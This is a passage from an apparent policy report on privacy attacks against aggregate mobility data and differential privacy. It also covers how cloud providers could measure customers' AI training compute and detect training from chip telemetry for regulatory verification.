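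Much of that success comes from people not moving. The app's users spent 76% of their time at their single most visited station, so a method that assumed everyone stayed there would already do quite well. The 73% was presumably measured on a sample of the operator's customers, because in a separate test of group size, accuracy fell from 99% with 1,000 people to around 50% with the full dataset of 100,000. Even so, a rebuilt trace that is right half the time can reveal somebody's home and workplace, and those two places were enough to tell over 95% of the rebuilt traces apart.

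When the researchers made the counts coarser, using administrative districts of about 100 base stations each instead of individual antennas, accuracy rose to 89% because a person's district is easier to guess. But the share of traces that could be distinguished by home and workplace fell to 62%, and each trace revealed less about where its owner had been.

D'Silva, Shahi and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the method in *Demystifying Trajectory Recovery From Ash* and tested it on open datasets, because Xu and colleagues could not publish their data. For groups of about 40 people in Beijing, the method placed people correctly at most 41% of the time, or 54% after improvements. For 197 taxis in Porto, the best result was 32%. D'Silva and colleagues conclude that the leak is real but that the original figures were too high for practical situations, because they depended on complete, regular counts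 of a fixed set of people with very regular habits. D'Silva and colleagues had to shift tracks from different dates onto a common week, so their own data was no more realistic, and neither set of figures is a good estimate for a typical operator.

The method's data requirements are more informative than its exact accuracy. It needs the count at every location for every time slot, with nothing suppressed and the same people present throughout. Most of the lockdown statistics fell far short of these requirements. Hungary's operators, for example, provided two totals per settlement per day, which is too little data to reconstruct anyone's commute.

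### Working out who is in a count

Membership inference is an attack that tries to determine only whether a particular person is in the data. It is harmful when everyone in the data shares something private. If a hospital publishes counts of its Alzheimer's patients' movements, anyone who can show that a person was counted learns that person's diagnosis.

*Knock Knock, Who's There?* (Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro, 2017) was the first study to test this on location counts. It used four weeks of journeys by the 10,000 most-used cards on London's public transport and three weeks of positions from 534 San Francisco taxis. In each trial, a program received hourly counts for a group and predicted whether a particular traveller was in it. The program was scored by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random group containing the traveller above a random group that does not. Guessing scores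 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

Larger groups protected people much better. When the attacker knew the movements of 1,100 London travellers, including the target, the best method scored 0.99 on groups of 10 and 0.83 on groups of 100, but its score was close to that of random guessing on groups of 500 or 1,000. Taxis were harder to detect than commuters because they don't go to the same places at the same times every day.

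The study's most alarming result, a score of 0.99 for groups of 9,500 commuters, is probably a poor guide to real releases. The attacker in that test had seen earlier counts for the same groups and knew which ones the target belonged to, so a program could score well by recognising the group without detecting the person. Guan, Cretu and colleagues (2024), in *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data*, reject this scenario as unrealistic because nobody would have a reason to publish who was in each group.

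Guan and colleagues' own attack is more worrying because the attacker needs to know only the target's movements, and nothing about anyone else's. They tested it on a month of call records from about 11,000 people in a Latin American city, using hourly counts for groups of 1,000 people at around 500 antennas. When the attacker knew every entry in the target's record, the attack scored 0.99.

For a group of 1,000 people, hourly counts at 500 antennas over 720 hours make 360,000 separate counts, most of them zero or very small. A person who makes a call at 3 a.m. in a quiet suburb may be the only one in that count. If the target was there at that hour and the count is zero, the target is certainly not in the group. Protection therefore depends more on the size of each published count, and on how many counts one person appears in, than on the number of people in the dataset.

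Some researchers have proposed releasing artificial traces, generated by a model trained on real ones, instead of counts. This doesn't reliably protect the people whose real traces were used. *A Dual Perspective on Synthetic Trajectory Generators* (2026) reports attacks that could determine whether a person's trace had been used to train such a model, with up to 98.5% accuracy.

### What a suppression threshold does

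The operators in the lockdown studies deleted counts below a threshold, which ranged from 5 to 20. Vespe and colleagues explain that each operator in the European Commission's project set its own threshold according to the size and population of its areas. Splitting the figures by age or sex pushed more of them below the threshold, so adding that detail meant deleting more counts. The Commission's researchers tested sample data for the risk of re-identification before relying on it, and restricted who could see even the derived figures.

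Thresholds do work against membership inference, but they also remove useful data. When Guan and colleagues deleted every count of five or less, the AUC of their attack fell below 0.55, barely better than guessing. But this also removed 99% of the non-zero counts, which leaves almost nothing to analyse in hourly counts at single antennas.

A threshold also leaves every count above it exact, and exact counts can be subtracted from each other. Suppose an operator deletes counts below 15 but publishes 412 travellers from a town and 409 from the same town without one of its villages. The difference reveals that three people travelled from the village. An operator can check for this within one table, but not against every table that it or somebody else may publish later.

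### Noise with a guarantee

Differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is an attempt to give a guarantee that holds whatever else an attacker knows. The publisher adds randomness to its results, so that the same data could have produced many different published figures. It then makes sure that adding or removing one party's records hardly changes how likely each figure is. In symbols, a method A satisfies the definition if

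Pr[A(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[A(D₂) ∈ S] + δ

for every pair of datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ by one party's records, and for every set S of possible results.

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much an observer can learn. If ε is 0, the results are equally likely with or without you, and nobody learns anything about you or about anything else. If ε is 0.66, no result can be more than 1.93 times as likely with you as without you. Someone who thought it 50% likely that you were in the data could become at most 66% sure after seeing the results. With an ε of 3, they could become up to 95% sure. The number δ (delta) is an allowance for rare exceptions, and publishers set it to zero or a tiny value.

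The standard method for counts is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The distribution's scale, which equals the average size of the noise, is set to the most that one party can change the count, divided by ε. If each phone is counted at most once, the scale is 1/ε. Removing one phone then shifts the probability curve for the published count by at most one, which changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e<sup>ε</sup>, as the definition requires.

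The table shows how noise affects the counts for the district where 30,000 phones leave their home cell on a normal Tuesday and 12,000 do so under lockdown. The middle column gives the range that would contain 95% of published counts, and the last column gives the drop in movement calculated when the two counts are at opposite ends of their ranges.

| ε | Average noise | Published count for 12,000 phones | Published fall (true fall 60%) |
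|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11,997 to 12,003 | 60.0% |
| 0.22 | 4.5 | 11,986 to 12,014 | 59.9% to 60.1% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 11,700 to 12,300 | 58.6% to 61.4% |

Even the strictest setting clearly shows that movement collapsed. With an ε of 0.22, a published figure of 12,003 is almost as likely if the true count is 11,999 as if it is 12,000, so it reveals almost nothing about whether a particular phone left home. The errors described earlier, such as short walks that the network misses, are far larger than the added noise. But the same noise would make a count of 12 useless, because the published figure could easily be 0 or 25.

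### One event, one day or one person

The definition depends on what counts as one party's records, which publishers have interpreted in several ways. Event-level privacy protects a single entry, such as one phone's presence at one antenna in one hour. User-day privacy protects all of a person's entries from one day, and user-level privacy protects all their entries in the dataset. The same ε gives very different protection in each case because privacy losses add up. If your phone appears in 20 counts today and each has an ε of 1, the guarantee for your whole day is an ε of 20, which puts no real limit on what an attacker could learn.

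Guan and colleagues compared event-level noise with user-day noise, using an ε of 1 for both. Event-level noise hardly weakened their attack, which still scored above 0.97 on the call records. The attack scored 0.84 even when the attacker knew only a random tenth of the target's movements and the publisher had also deleted every count of one or less. User-day noise brought the score below 0.55.

To provide the stronger user-day guarantee, the researchers had to cap each person at 20 entries a day and add noise with an average size of 20 to every count. Most non-zero counts in the table are five or less, so the noise hides nearly all of them. But in a daily district total that counts each phone once, a phone contributes only one entry a day, so the user-day guarantee needs no more noise than the event-level one.

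### What Google published, and what it guaranteed

The best-known use of differential privacy in the pandemic was Google's Community Mobility Reports, which began on 2 April 2020. They used data from people who had switched on location history to show how time spent at home and visits to shops, parks, stations and workplaces had changed in each area. The paper *Google COVID-19 Community Mobility Reports* (Aktay, Bavadekar and colleagues, 2020) describes the method and gives its settings in unusual detail.

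Google's privacy guarantee covered one day of one person's data. To limit each person's contribution, Google counted a user at most once a day for a given kind of place in a given area, and in at most four such combinations at each geographic level, dropping any others at random. This reduced accuracy only slightly, because 99% of US users had three or fewer combinations at county level. Google then added noise with an ε of 0.11 to national and state counts and 0.22 to county counts. The 0.22 row of the table above therefore shows the noise that Google would have added to the count for a county with 12,000 visitors.

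Google added more noise to totals of time at home because one person can change a total by many hours. For a county, the noise had an average size of 109 hours, or about half a minute per person when spread over 12,000 people.

The company also removed any figure with fewer than 100 users after noise was added, and any area smaller than three square kilometres. Applying these cut-offs to figures that already contain noise causes no further loss of privacy. A last filter removed percentage changes that had at least a 5% chance of being wrong by more than ten percentage points. A small county where park visitors fell from 200 to 120 would fail this test. This system therefore withholds figures for small places, whereas a system without noise might have published them exactly.

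The guarantee is weaker than the individual settings suggest. A person's visits to public places could use up an ε of 1.76 a day across all geographic levels, and time at home and attendance at work another 0.44 each, for a daily total of 2.64. In the worst case, an attacker who thought it 50% likely that a person's data for a certain day was included could become 93% sure. The formal guarantee covers one day of a person's data, not the whole pandemic. Over a week the total ε is about 18, which does very little to limit what an attacker could learn. These are upper limits for an attacker who knows everybody else's data, and the practical risk from a few county percentages is surely much smaller.

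A sharper dispute arose over a different Google dataset, which counted weekly trips between pairs of places and drew on 300 million users of Google Maps. Researchers who used it for a 2019 study of cities reported an ε of 0.66 and wrote that an attacker could improve on a random guess about whether someone was in the data by at most about 16 percentage points. Houssiau, Rocher and de Montjoye pointed out in *On the difficulty of achieving Differential Privacy in practice* (2022) that this limit holds only for a person who makes a single trip. One of the three looked up his own trips for a week and found 39, of which 32 were different. By their calculation, an attacker could be 95.4% certain that he was in the data.

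They also estimated the guarantee for any user. With up to 70 different trips a week, ε for a person's whole week would be 70 × 0.66, or about 46, and for a year of data it could reach 2,400.

In *Reply to*, the original team (Bassolas, Barbosa-Filho and colleagues, 2022) answered that the guarantee had always applied to one trip between two areas in one week, and conceded that they should have said so more clearly. They added that the areas were grid cells of about 1.3 square kilometres, which would merge some of the 32 trips. They also called the attack unrealistic because it assumes an attacker who already has everybody's records except the target's.

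Houssiau and colleagues are right about the guarantee. The limit of 16 points on an attacker's gain did not cover a person, though readers would naturally assume that it did. The two sides disagree less about the practical danger than they seem to, since the critics also say that such an attacker is probably unrealistic when only trusted researchers receive the data. Google kept the same settings for a dataset it shared with COVID-19 researchers. *Interplay between intra-urban population density and mobility* (2021), which used that dataset, gives an ε of 0.66 "per metric" and a cut-off of 100 users.

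According to the review *Anonymization*, most uses of differential privacy have had settings too loose to rule out every attack in theory, though there is growing evidence that they can still protect people well in practice. The results of Guan and colleagues suggest that how well they do so depends heavily on the unit the guarantee covers. Anyone publishing mobility counts should probably state the ε for a whole person over the whole period, even when it is embarrassingly high.

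### How much each member contributes

The lockdown figures could be both useful and private because each person made up a tiny part of them. If one member can contribute at most a share s of the total, the average noise needed to hide that member is s/ε of the total. For one phone among 12,000 and an ε of 0.22, the noise is 0.04% of the total. If one member could supply a tenth of the total, as can happen when only a few large members are counted, the noise at the same ε would be 45% and the published figure would be nearly useless.

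Capping contributions, as Google did, keeps s small, but it helps only if few people exceed the cap. If the largest members account for most of the activity, a cap removes most of what the analyst wanted to measure.

The verifier's question also has to be about the group. Differential privacy hides what any one person did, so a verifier who needs to know whether a particular phone left home cannot get the answer from a differentially private figure. The figure can still reveal that a district ignored the lockdown, and its residents may suffer for that whether or not they stayed home.

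## Measuring how much computation a cloud customer has used

Governments could judge a lockdown from the total for a whole district, but a verifier checking a compute threshold needs to know how many operations one customer's rented chips performed. In a 2024 paper, Heim and colleagues called estimating this number "compute accounting". Egan and Heim, who both co-wrote that paper, had already proposed in 2023 that cloud providers track each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a regulatory threshold, as Ansari recounts in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

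### Five levels of data

Heim and colleagues sort the information that a provider could use into five levels.

| Level | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Yes | Yes, by giving false details |
| Billing | Type of hardware, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster | Power draw, network traffic between nodes | Yes | Partly, by changing the program, probably at a cost in speed |
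| Node | How busy each chip's cores and memory are | Some do | Partly, at a similar cost |
| Workload content | Code, data, training settings | No, by design | Does not arise |

Billing records are the hardest to alter because a customer can't use chips without being billed for them. To alter the cluster and node readings, a customer has to change what the machines do, for instance by running pointless calculations, which wastes expensive rented time. Using a false name is easier, but so few customers rent tens of thousands of chips that a provider could investigate each one, as banks do with risky clients.

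This table rests on fairly thin evidence, namely privacy policies and six interviews from the winter of 2023–24. Later assessments add less support than they seem to. For example, Ansari rates billing and usage records as "currently deployable" for monitoring, but bases that rating largely on Heim and colleagues.

### What AI clouds can see today

Compute accounting requires only the number of chips and how heavily they were used. *Workload Intelligence*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, seems to conflict with the table because it describes customers' work as largely opaque to the cloud platform. But the paper is mostly about what a job needs, such as whether it can survive an interruption.

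Companies that specialise in renting out AI clusters also have a strong reason to monitor their machines, because chips often break. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes.

CoreWeave, one of these companies, rents out "bare metal", meaning whole machines without the software layer that creates virtual machines, according to SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*. Although this leaves none of its own software between the customer and the hardware, CoreWeave can still monitor the servers in its managed service. It pre-installs a chip-monitoring tool called DCGM on all of them and runs the platform that stores the readings. While customers' jobs are running, it collects telemetry and checks logs for anomalies. The dashboard described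 in CoreWeave's *Node details* covers each server's chip temperatures, operating-system events and job queue, so the platform holds even the scheduling data that other cloud providers may lack.

Only some providers collected node-level data in 2024, but collecting it now looks routine at this kind of company. NVIDIA's *Metrics and Telemetry* lists each chip's arithmetic activity, memory traffic and link traffic among the standard readings in its cluster software. Crusoe's *CMK Telemetry* describes similar measurements, taken every 60 seconds on a cloud that uses virtual machines. Crusoe keeps them for 30 days, so at the end of a 90-day training run, the readings from the first 60 days would be gone unless somebody had copied them.

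Not every bare-metal provider will have this much data. NVIDIA also offers management software that treats the rented machine as untrusted and doesn't impose an operating system on it. A provider working this way can't count on having a monitoring program inside the machine. It can still bill for the hardware and measure power and network traffic from outside, so it would have billing and cluster data but perhaps not node data.

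### From chips to operations

The basic formula for compute accounting is

C = N × L × H × U

where C is the total number of operations, N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the peak number of operations that one chip can do per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak that the chips achieved on average.

A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP lasting 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, would need about 38,200 H100 chips at 34% utilisation. An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so at that utilisation it performs about 336 trillion a second, or 2.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> over the 90 days. Dividing 10<sup>26</sup> by this total gives the number of chips.

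That is well below the 60,000 or so that Heim and colleagues give without showing the calculation. At the 16-bit peak, 60,000 chips would perform 1.57 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days, more than 50% above the threshold. Their figure would be right for a run of 57 days, a utilisation of 22%, or a chip with a peak of about 630 trillion operations per second, so they may have used a different value for one of these and not updated the footnote.

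A provider that flagged customers only when they reached 60,000 chips would miss one that passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by running 40,000 H100s for 86 days.

Newer chips lower the figure much further. NVIDIA lists peak speeds for its 2026 chip, Rubin, in several number formats. Chips work faster when they store each number in fewer bits, and developers have been moving parts of training to shorter formats.

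| Chip and number format | Peak (trillion operations a second) | Chips for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days at 34% |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 989 | 38,200 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 4,000 | 9,500 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 17,500 | 2,200 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 35,000 | 1,100 |

NVIDIA sells Rubin chips in racks of 72, so the last row is about 15 racks. That row is probably optimistic, because some training steps need longer numbers and run more slowly, so 34% of the 4-bit peak is hard to reach. Even so, many more customers could afford 1,100 or 2,200 chips than 38,200, and a provider would have to look at all of those customers. NVIDIA gives an example of a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips. At 34% utilisation, they would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about three weeks with 16-bit numbers, or in two and a half days with 4-bit numbers.

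The number format is a serious problem for accounting because it doesn't appear on the bill. Suppose a customer rents 2,000 Rubin chips for 90 days. At 34% utilisation, they perform 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations if the work is all 16-bit and 1.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> if it is all 4-bit, so the same bill could be for a run well below the threshold or one well above it. When jobs in different formats share a chip, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the shortest format. This is cautious, but on Rubin it could overstate the computation used in 16-bit training almost ninefold.

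### Why a bill gives only an upper bound

A bill shows how much computation a customer could have done, but not how the customer divided it up. A customer who rents 40,000 H100s for 90 days and runs them at 34% utilization performs 1.05 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That could be one training run above the threshold, two runs of half the size, or half the time spent on training and half on answering users' questions. The total is only an upper bound on the size of any single run. Telling these cases apart requires workload classification, which has its own errors.

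This bound holds only if the assumed utilisation is at least as high as the customer's actual utilisation. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation in language-model training at between 20% and 60%. For a customer with 20,000 H100s over 90 days, that means between 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 9.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A provider that assumed 34% would calculate 5.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which a well-run project could easily exceed. Only an assumption of 100% utilisation gives a total that no customer can exceed, in this case 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, but no real training run comes close to it.

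A bound of this kind is most useful for ruling customers out. At peak speed, 5,000 H100s running for 90 days could perform 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations with 16-bit numbers, or about twice that with 8-bit numbers. Both totals are below 10<sup>26</sup>, so the provider can be sure without looking at any telemetry that this customer did not cross the threshold on those machines. Customers whose bound is above the threshold may still be innocent, like people whose phones left their home cell during a lockdown, and Heim and colleagues treat a high total as grounds for a closer look.

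They also recommend recording the rate of computation as well as the total. A customer could do half of a training run at one provider and finish it at another, so that neither provider's total reaches the threshold. But each provider would see a customer computing at the rate of a very large run.

Network records can narrow the bound, because two groups of machines with no fast connection between them are unlikely to be working on the same run. The largest connected group therefore limits the run's size. In *LLMPrism*, Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025) also separated a customer's individual jobs. They worked on a training platform with Huawei Cloud, where the provider knew which machines each customer had rented but not how many jobs were running on them.

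The platform's network switches record the source, destination, size and time of each flow of data. During training, chips send data only to other chips working on the same job. Jiang and colleagues' program takes the flows from a short period, such as one minute, and puts any two chips that exchanged data into the same group. Some chips within a machine exchange data only over internal links, which the switches don't record, so a single job may first appear as several groups. The program then merges groups that occupy exactly the same set of machines. Jiang and colleagues report that it identified the jobs with 100% accuracy.

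The users of this platform had no reason to hide anything, so the result shows only that the method works on honest customers. The method also identifies individual jobs, but a long training run may consist of many jobs in a row. A developer might restart after a fault, or pause for a month and then continue with new data. To count these jobs as one run, the provider would need to know that the later job started from the weights the earlier one produced, and weights are customer content.

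### What measured utilisation adds

If the provider has node-level data, it can replace the assumed utilisation with a measured one. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, describe how NVIDIA does this on its own clusters without touching anybody's code. Nearly all the arithmetic in AI training consists of multiplying matrices, which a GPU does in special circuits called tensor cores. The researchers need only two readings from each chip:

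U ≈ (share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores are active) × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

The second factor, clock speed, is necessary because chips slow down when they get hot or draw too much power. If the tensor cores are active in half of all cycles and the clock is running at 80% of its maximum speed, utilisation is about 40%. Each clock reading covers only an instant, so the researchers average many readings.

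Pedersen and colleagues tested the formula on matrix multiplications whose exact number of operations they knew. The estimates were within two percentage points of the true utilisation after one correction, for the extra operations caused by padding. Chips process matrices in tiles of fixed size and fill incomplete tiles with zeros, so they perform more operations than the mathematics requires. Padding added 2% to 5% on average for large matrices, but could add more than half for very small ones.

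The researchers then compared the formula's results with the utilisation calculated by the software of 608 real training jobs. The correlation was 0.78, which is good but leaves a lot of disagreement, some of it due to mistakes in the jobs' software. For one job on 288 chips, the software reported a utilisation of 54% while the chips' counters showed 26%, because the software used a formula that did not suit the model's design. That developer would have overstated its computation by a factor of two without intending to deceive anyone, so a regulator should be careful about treating such a gap as evidence of fraud.

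Measured utilisation can also be far from what a verifier would assume. In a two-week review of several large NVIDIA clusters, training averaged about 20% utilisation, whereas NVIDIA considers 35% to 50% healthy. A verifier who assumed Heim and colleagues' figure of 34% would have overestimated the computation on those clusters by about 70%.

The formula gives a share of the peak speed for whichever number format the chip is using. This suits NVIDIA's engineers, who want to know whether expensive chips are being wasted, but a verifier also needs to know the format, because a reading of 40% on a Rubin chip could mean 1.6 quadrillion operations a second or 14 quadrillion. Pedersen and colleagues counted the operations in each format in their controlled tests, but they used a kind of profiling tool that slows jobs down and that each user has to run separately. Until providers can collect such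 counts routinely, they will probably have to ask customers which format they used.

These counters were also not designed to withstand a dishonest customer. Ansari notes that they exist for debugging and that software can access them through the chip's firmware, and considers them the weakest of the proposed ways to meter computation on the chip. A provider that doesn't trust them can instead use power readings from outside the machine. These are less precise, because power does not rise in proportion to the work done, but they may still put an upper limit on how much computation was possible.

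### How the European Commission counts training compute

EU law leaves the first estimate to the developer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods for making it, and developers can choose either. ("Providers" here are the companies that bring models to market, not cloud providers.)

The hardware-based method uses the formula above. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model took 370,000 GPU-hours to train on H100s. Multiplying those hours by 3,600 seconds per hour, a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50% gives about 6.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

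The architecture-based method doesn't involve the hardware at all. For most large language models, the number of operations is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in training. Each token costs about two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the weights. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore took about 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. This shortcut is quite accurate. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B it gives 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and Erben and colleagues get 4.06 × 10<sup>25</sup> from a more detailed calculation. But a cloud provider can't use it without the size of the model and of its training data, which developers often keep secret.

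The European Commission accepts any method the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider with only billing records would struggle to meet that standard because those records don't show utilisation. In the example with 370,000 GPU-hours, utilisation between 20% and 60% gives totals from 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> to 7.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> floating-point operations. The standard looks achievable if the provider has measured utilisation and knows the number format, since an error of two percentage points in a utilisation of 35% changes the total by only about 6%.

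Under the guidelines, developers count operations equally, whatever their number format. They can leave out tests of the finished model, failed experiments, and calculations that the chips repeat to save memory. But they must count the computation used to generate artificial training data that isn't publicly accessible, including any data they later throw away.

Chip counters can't be used to make these distinctions. Their readings are much the same whether a model is writing text for users or text to train its successor, but only the second job counts as training compute. For this reason, Erben and colleagues advised against excluding particular techniques, noting that a developer would have to run the excluded work on separate hardware to measure it separately. The artificial data may also come from another company's machines. The legal total can then be higher than any figure the main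 provider could calculate from its own records, so the provider's figure is no longer an upper bound.

Cloud records can still help check what developers report. According to Ansari, as of April 2026 the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical way to verify them. Erben and colleagues propose that regulators compare a developer's figure with one based on data from its cloud provider.

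Such a comparison would catch only large discrepancies. The hardware-based and architecture-based estimates can differ by a factor of two even when everyone is honest, and Erben and colleagues suggest treating a difference of more than a factor of ten as implausible. A developer that used 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP but reported 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> would appear to fall below the EU's threshold for its strictest duties, which is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The comparison would not expose this because the two figures differ by a factor of only 1.7.

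## Telling AI training from other work by telemetry

A cloud provider can't tell from a customer's total computation whether the chips were training one very large model or answering users' questions. To find out, it needs workload classification, which means using telemetry to identify the kind of work the chips are doing. This can work only if training looks different in telemetry from everything else customers run.

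### Why training leaves a trace

Training repeats the same cycle for each batch of data. In the forward pass, the chips run the batch through the model to get its predictions. In the backward pass, they calculate how much each weight contributed to the errors, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. The optimizer, a part of the training program, then adjusts the weights. A chip doing inference performs only the forward pass.

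Adjusting the weights may be the easiest step of training to recognise, though it takes little arithmetic. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a current probe outside the operator's control to monitor an NVIDIA H200 running 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. During the adjustment, the chip mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so its power draw briefly dips. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models not used to train it.

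A large training run also shows up in network traffic. Thousands of chips each do part of the work and must combine their results every cycle, so they exchange data in a regular rhythm. Heim and colleagues expected the training of the most capable models to show this rhythm, along with fairly constant chip utilisation and little internet traffic.

Serving a model to users produces a less regular load than training, because the chips are busier when more people are asking questions. Every question and answer also crosses the data centre's external network connection. Scientific computing is harder to tell from training. A climate simulation can also keep many chips busy for weeks while they exchange results, and Ansari concludes that power draw alone cannot distinguish the two.

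| | Large training run | Serving a model | Scientific computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip activity | High and steady for weeks | Varies with demand | Often high and steady |
| Traffic between machines | Heavy, in a regular cycle | Follows users' requests | Often heavy and regular |
| Traffic with the internet | Little | Constant | Usually little |
| Number formats | Mostly short | Mostly short | Mostly long |

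Number formats would settle many of the cases that power draw leaves open, but providers don't routinely collect counts by format.

A single reading is not enough to identify training, as Rahman and Tajdari showed in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100 and looked at arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. In 101 of them, it fell within the range typical of training. The arithmetic intensity of a language model processing a prompt was almost the same as that of training.

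Rahman and Tajdari also argue that training's energy use can't be hidden, because the backward pass makes training about three times as energy-intensive as inference per token. That is true, but the provider doesn't know how many tokens the chips have processed. A chatbot that handles three times as many tokens as a training run will use about as much energy, so the provider has to look at how the readings change over time.

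### An early result from MIT

In 2022, researchers published telemetry from more than 3,000 AI-chip jobs on the MIT Supercloud, a university computing cluster. Classifiers developed on this data reached 95% accuracy, an early result that Heim et al. and Ansari both cite.

It is unclear which task the classifiers performed with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues describe it as distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures, while Ansari describes it as identifying AI training. If the task was to tell architectures apart, a classifier could do it perfectly and still be unable to tell training from inference.

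Heim and colleagues doubted that the result would apply to a commercial cloud for reasons beyond the 5% error rate. The study's researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, so the software and datasets were probably more uniform than those a cloud's customers would use. Studies of this kind also covered few types of hardware and few job sizes.

### A classifier built on nine counters

Rahman and Tajdari's June 2026 study is a much better test. They took nine readings a second from each chip through NVML, NVIDIA's standard monitoring library. The readings cover how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data the chip sends to and receives from the rest of the machine.

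Taking these readings doesn't noticeably slow a job down. By contrast, Rahman and Tajdari report that an earlier system, WAVE, relies on a profiling tool that adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time. A one-day job would then take 13 to 54 days.

The researchers recorded 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200 data-centre GPU. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work, such as physics simulation, cryptocurrency mining or video rendering. They disguised the training in 421 of the runs.

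The classifier is a random forest, a collection of decision trees (here, 400) that vote on the answer. Rahman and Tajdari cut the records into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each, such as the average power draw and how regularly it rises and falls. The version they designed for practical use has one forest to detect AI work and another to detect training. The second forest's inputs exclude absolute levels of power and memory use, so it can't memorise how much power a particular model draws on a particular chip.

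The classifier was 98.2% accurate on runs it had not seen. It detected 98.9% of the training windows and correctly cleared 96.9% of the windows that were not training. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest deliberately disguised work.

Rahman and Tajdari present the 98.2% figure as the result for ordinary work, but they calculated it from 1,396 of their 1,404 runs, so it must include nearly all of the disguised ones. For new runs of undisguised work, they report 100% accuracy when the classifier already had examples from every GPU model.

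When Rahman and Tajdari developed the classifier on all but one of the ordinary workloads and tested it on the one left out, accuracy averaged 97.6%. This test is probably more relevant, because a provider constantly encounters programs it has never seen.

New hardware seems to be less of a problem if the classifier is trained on a variety of chips. A classifier trained on eight GPU models was at least 99.4% accurate on the ninth, but one trained on a single consumer chip was often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips.

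The study's biggest weakness is its scale. No run used more than eight chips, all in one machine, whereas the largest training runs use tens of thousands. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger runs to be easier to recognise because the chips have to communicate more. This is plausible, and their classifier did very well on training that used several chips, but eight chips are too few to confirm it. They say the classifier learned to recognise traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between chips in the same machine. None of the nine counters measures this traffic, so the classifier must have picked it up indirectly, perhaps from its effect on chip activity.

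Their data also leaves out some common kinds of work, including serving many users at once, which is what a provider most needs to distinguish from training. They tested only NVIDIA chips, although some large developers use Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

All of these results depend on counters that nobody has tampered with. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone with privileged control of the host machine can reset or forge them. On bare-metal rentals, the customer may have that control.

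### How many alarms would be wrong

If a cloud hosts 1,000 large jobs and 10 of them are training, then at Rahman and Tajdari's rates the classifier would flag about 10 training jobs and about 30 of the other 990. About three quarters of the flagged jobs would not be training, even though the classifier classifies about 97% of jobs correctly.

In Rahman and Tajdari's data, 97.4% of the alarms were correct, because most of their runs were training. If 500 of the 1,000 jobs were training, the classifier would raise about 495 correct alarms and 15 false ones. Training is probably much more common among customers with tens of thousands of chips than among customers in general, so a provider can reduce the share of false alarms by checking only its largest customers.

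These figures are illustrative, because the rates apply to 30-second windows, not whole jobs. A 90-day job contains 259,200 windows for every chip. A provider that flagged a job after a single alarm would flag nearly everyone. If it waited until most windows over a week looked like training, occasional false alarms would no longer matter.

However, monitoring a job for longer corrects only intermittent errors. An inference job that happens to have the same rhythm as training will have it all week. The study can't show how often this happens, because its runs lasted less than three minutes on average.

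*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports false alarms per hour, which is a more useful unit for a provider that monitors continuously. The system used an external probe on one GPU and raised an alarm only when three out of five consecutive windows looked wrong. Over a day of testing, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

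At that rate, a 90-day job would set off about 245 false alarms per chip. One alarm is too little data to estimate the rate precisely, but the true rate would have to be far lower for a provider to investigate every alarm. Kimpson's system responds within seconds, which is useful for catching brief episodes. Someone looking for a training run that lasts weeks can wait much longer and ignore alarms that don't persist.

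### Asking customers what they are running

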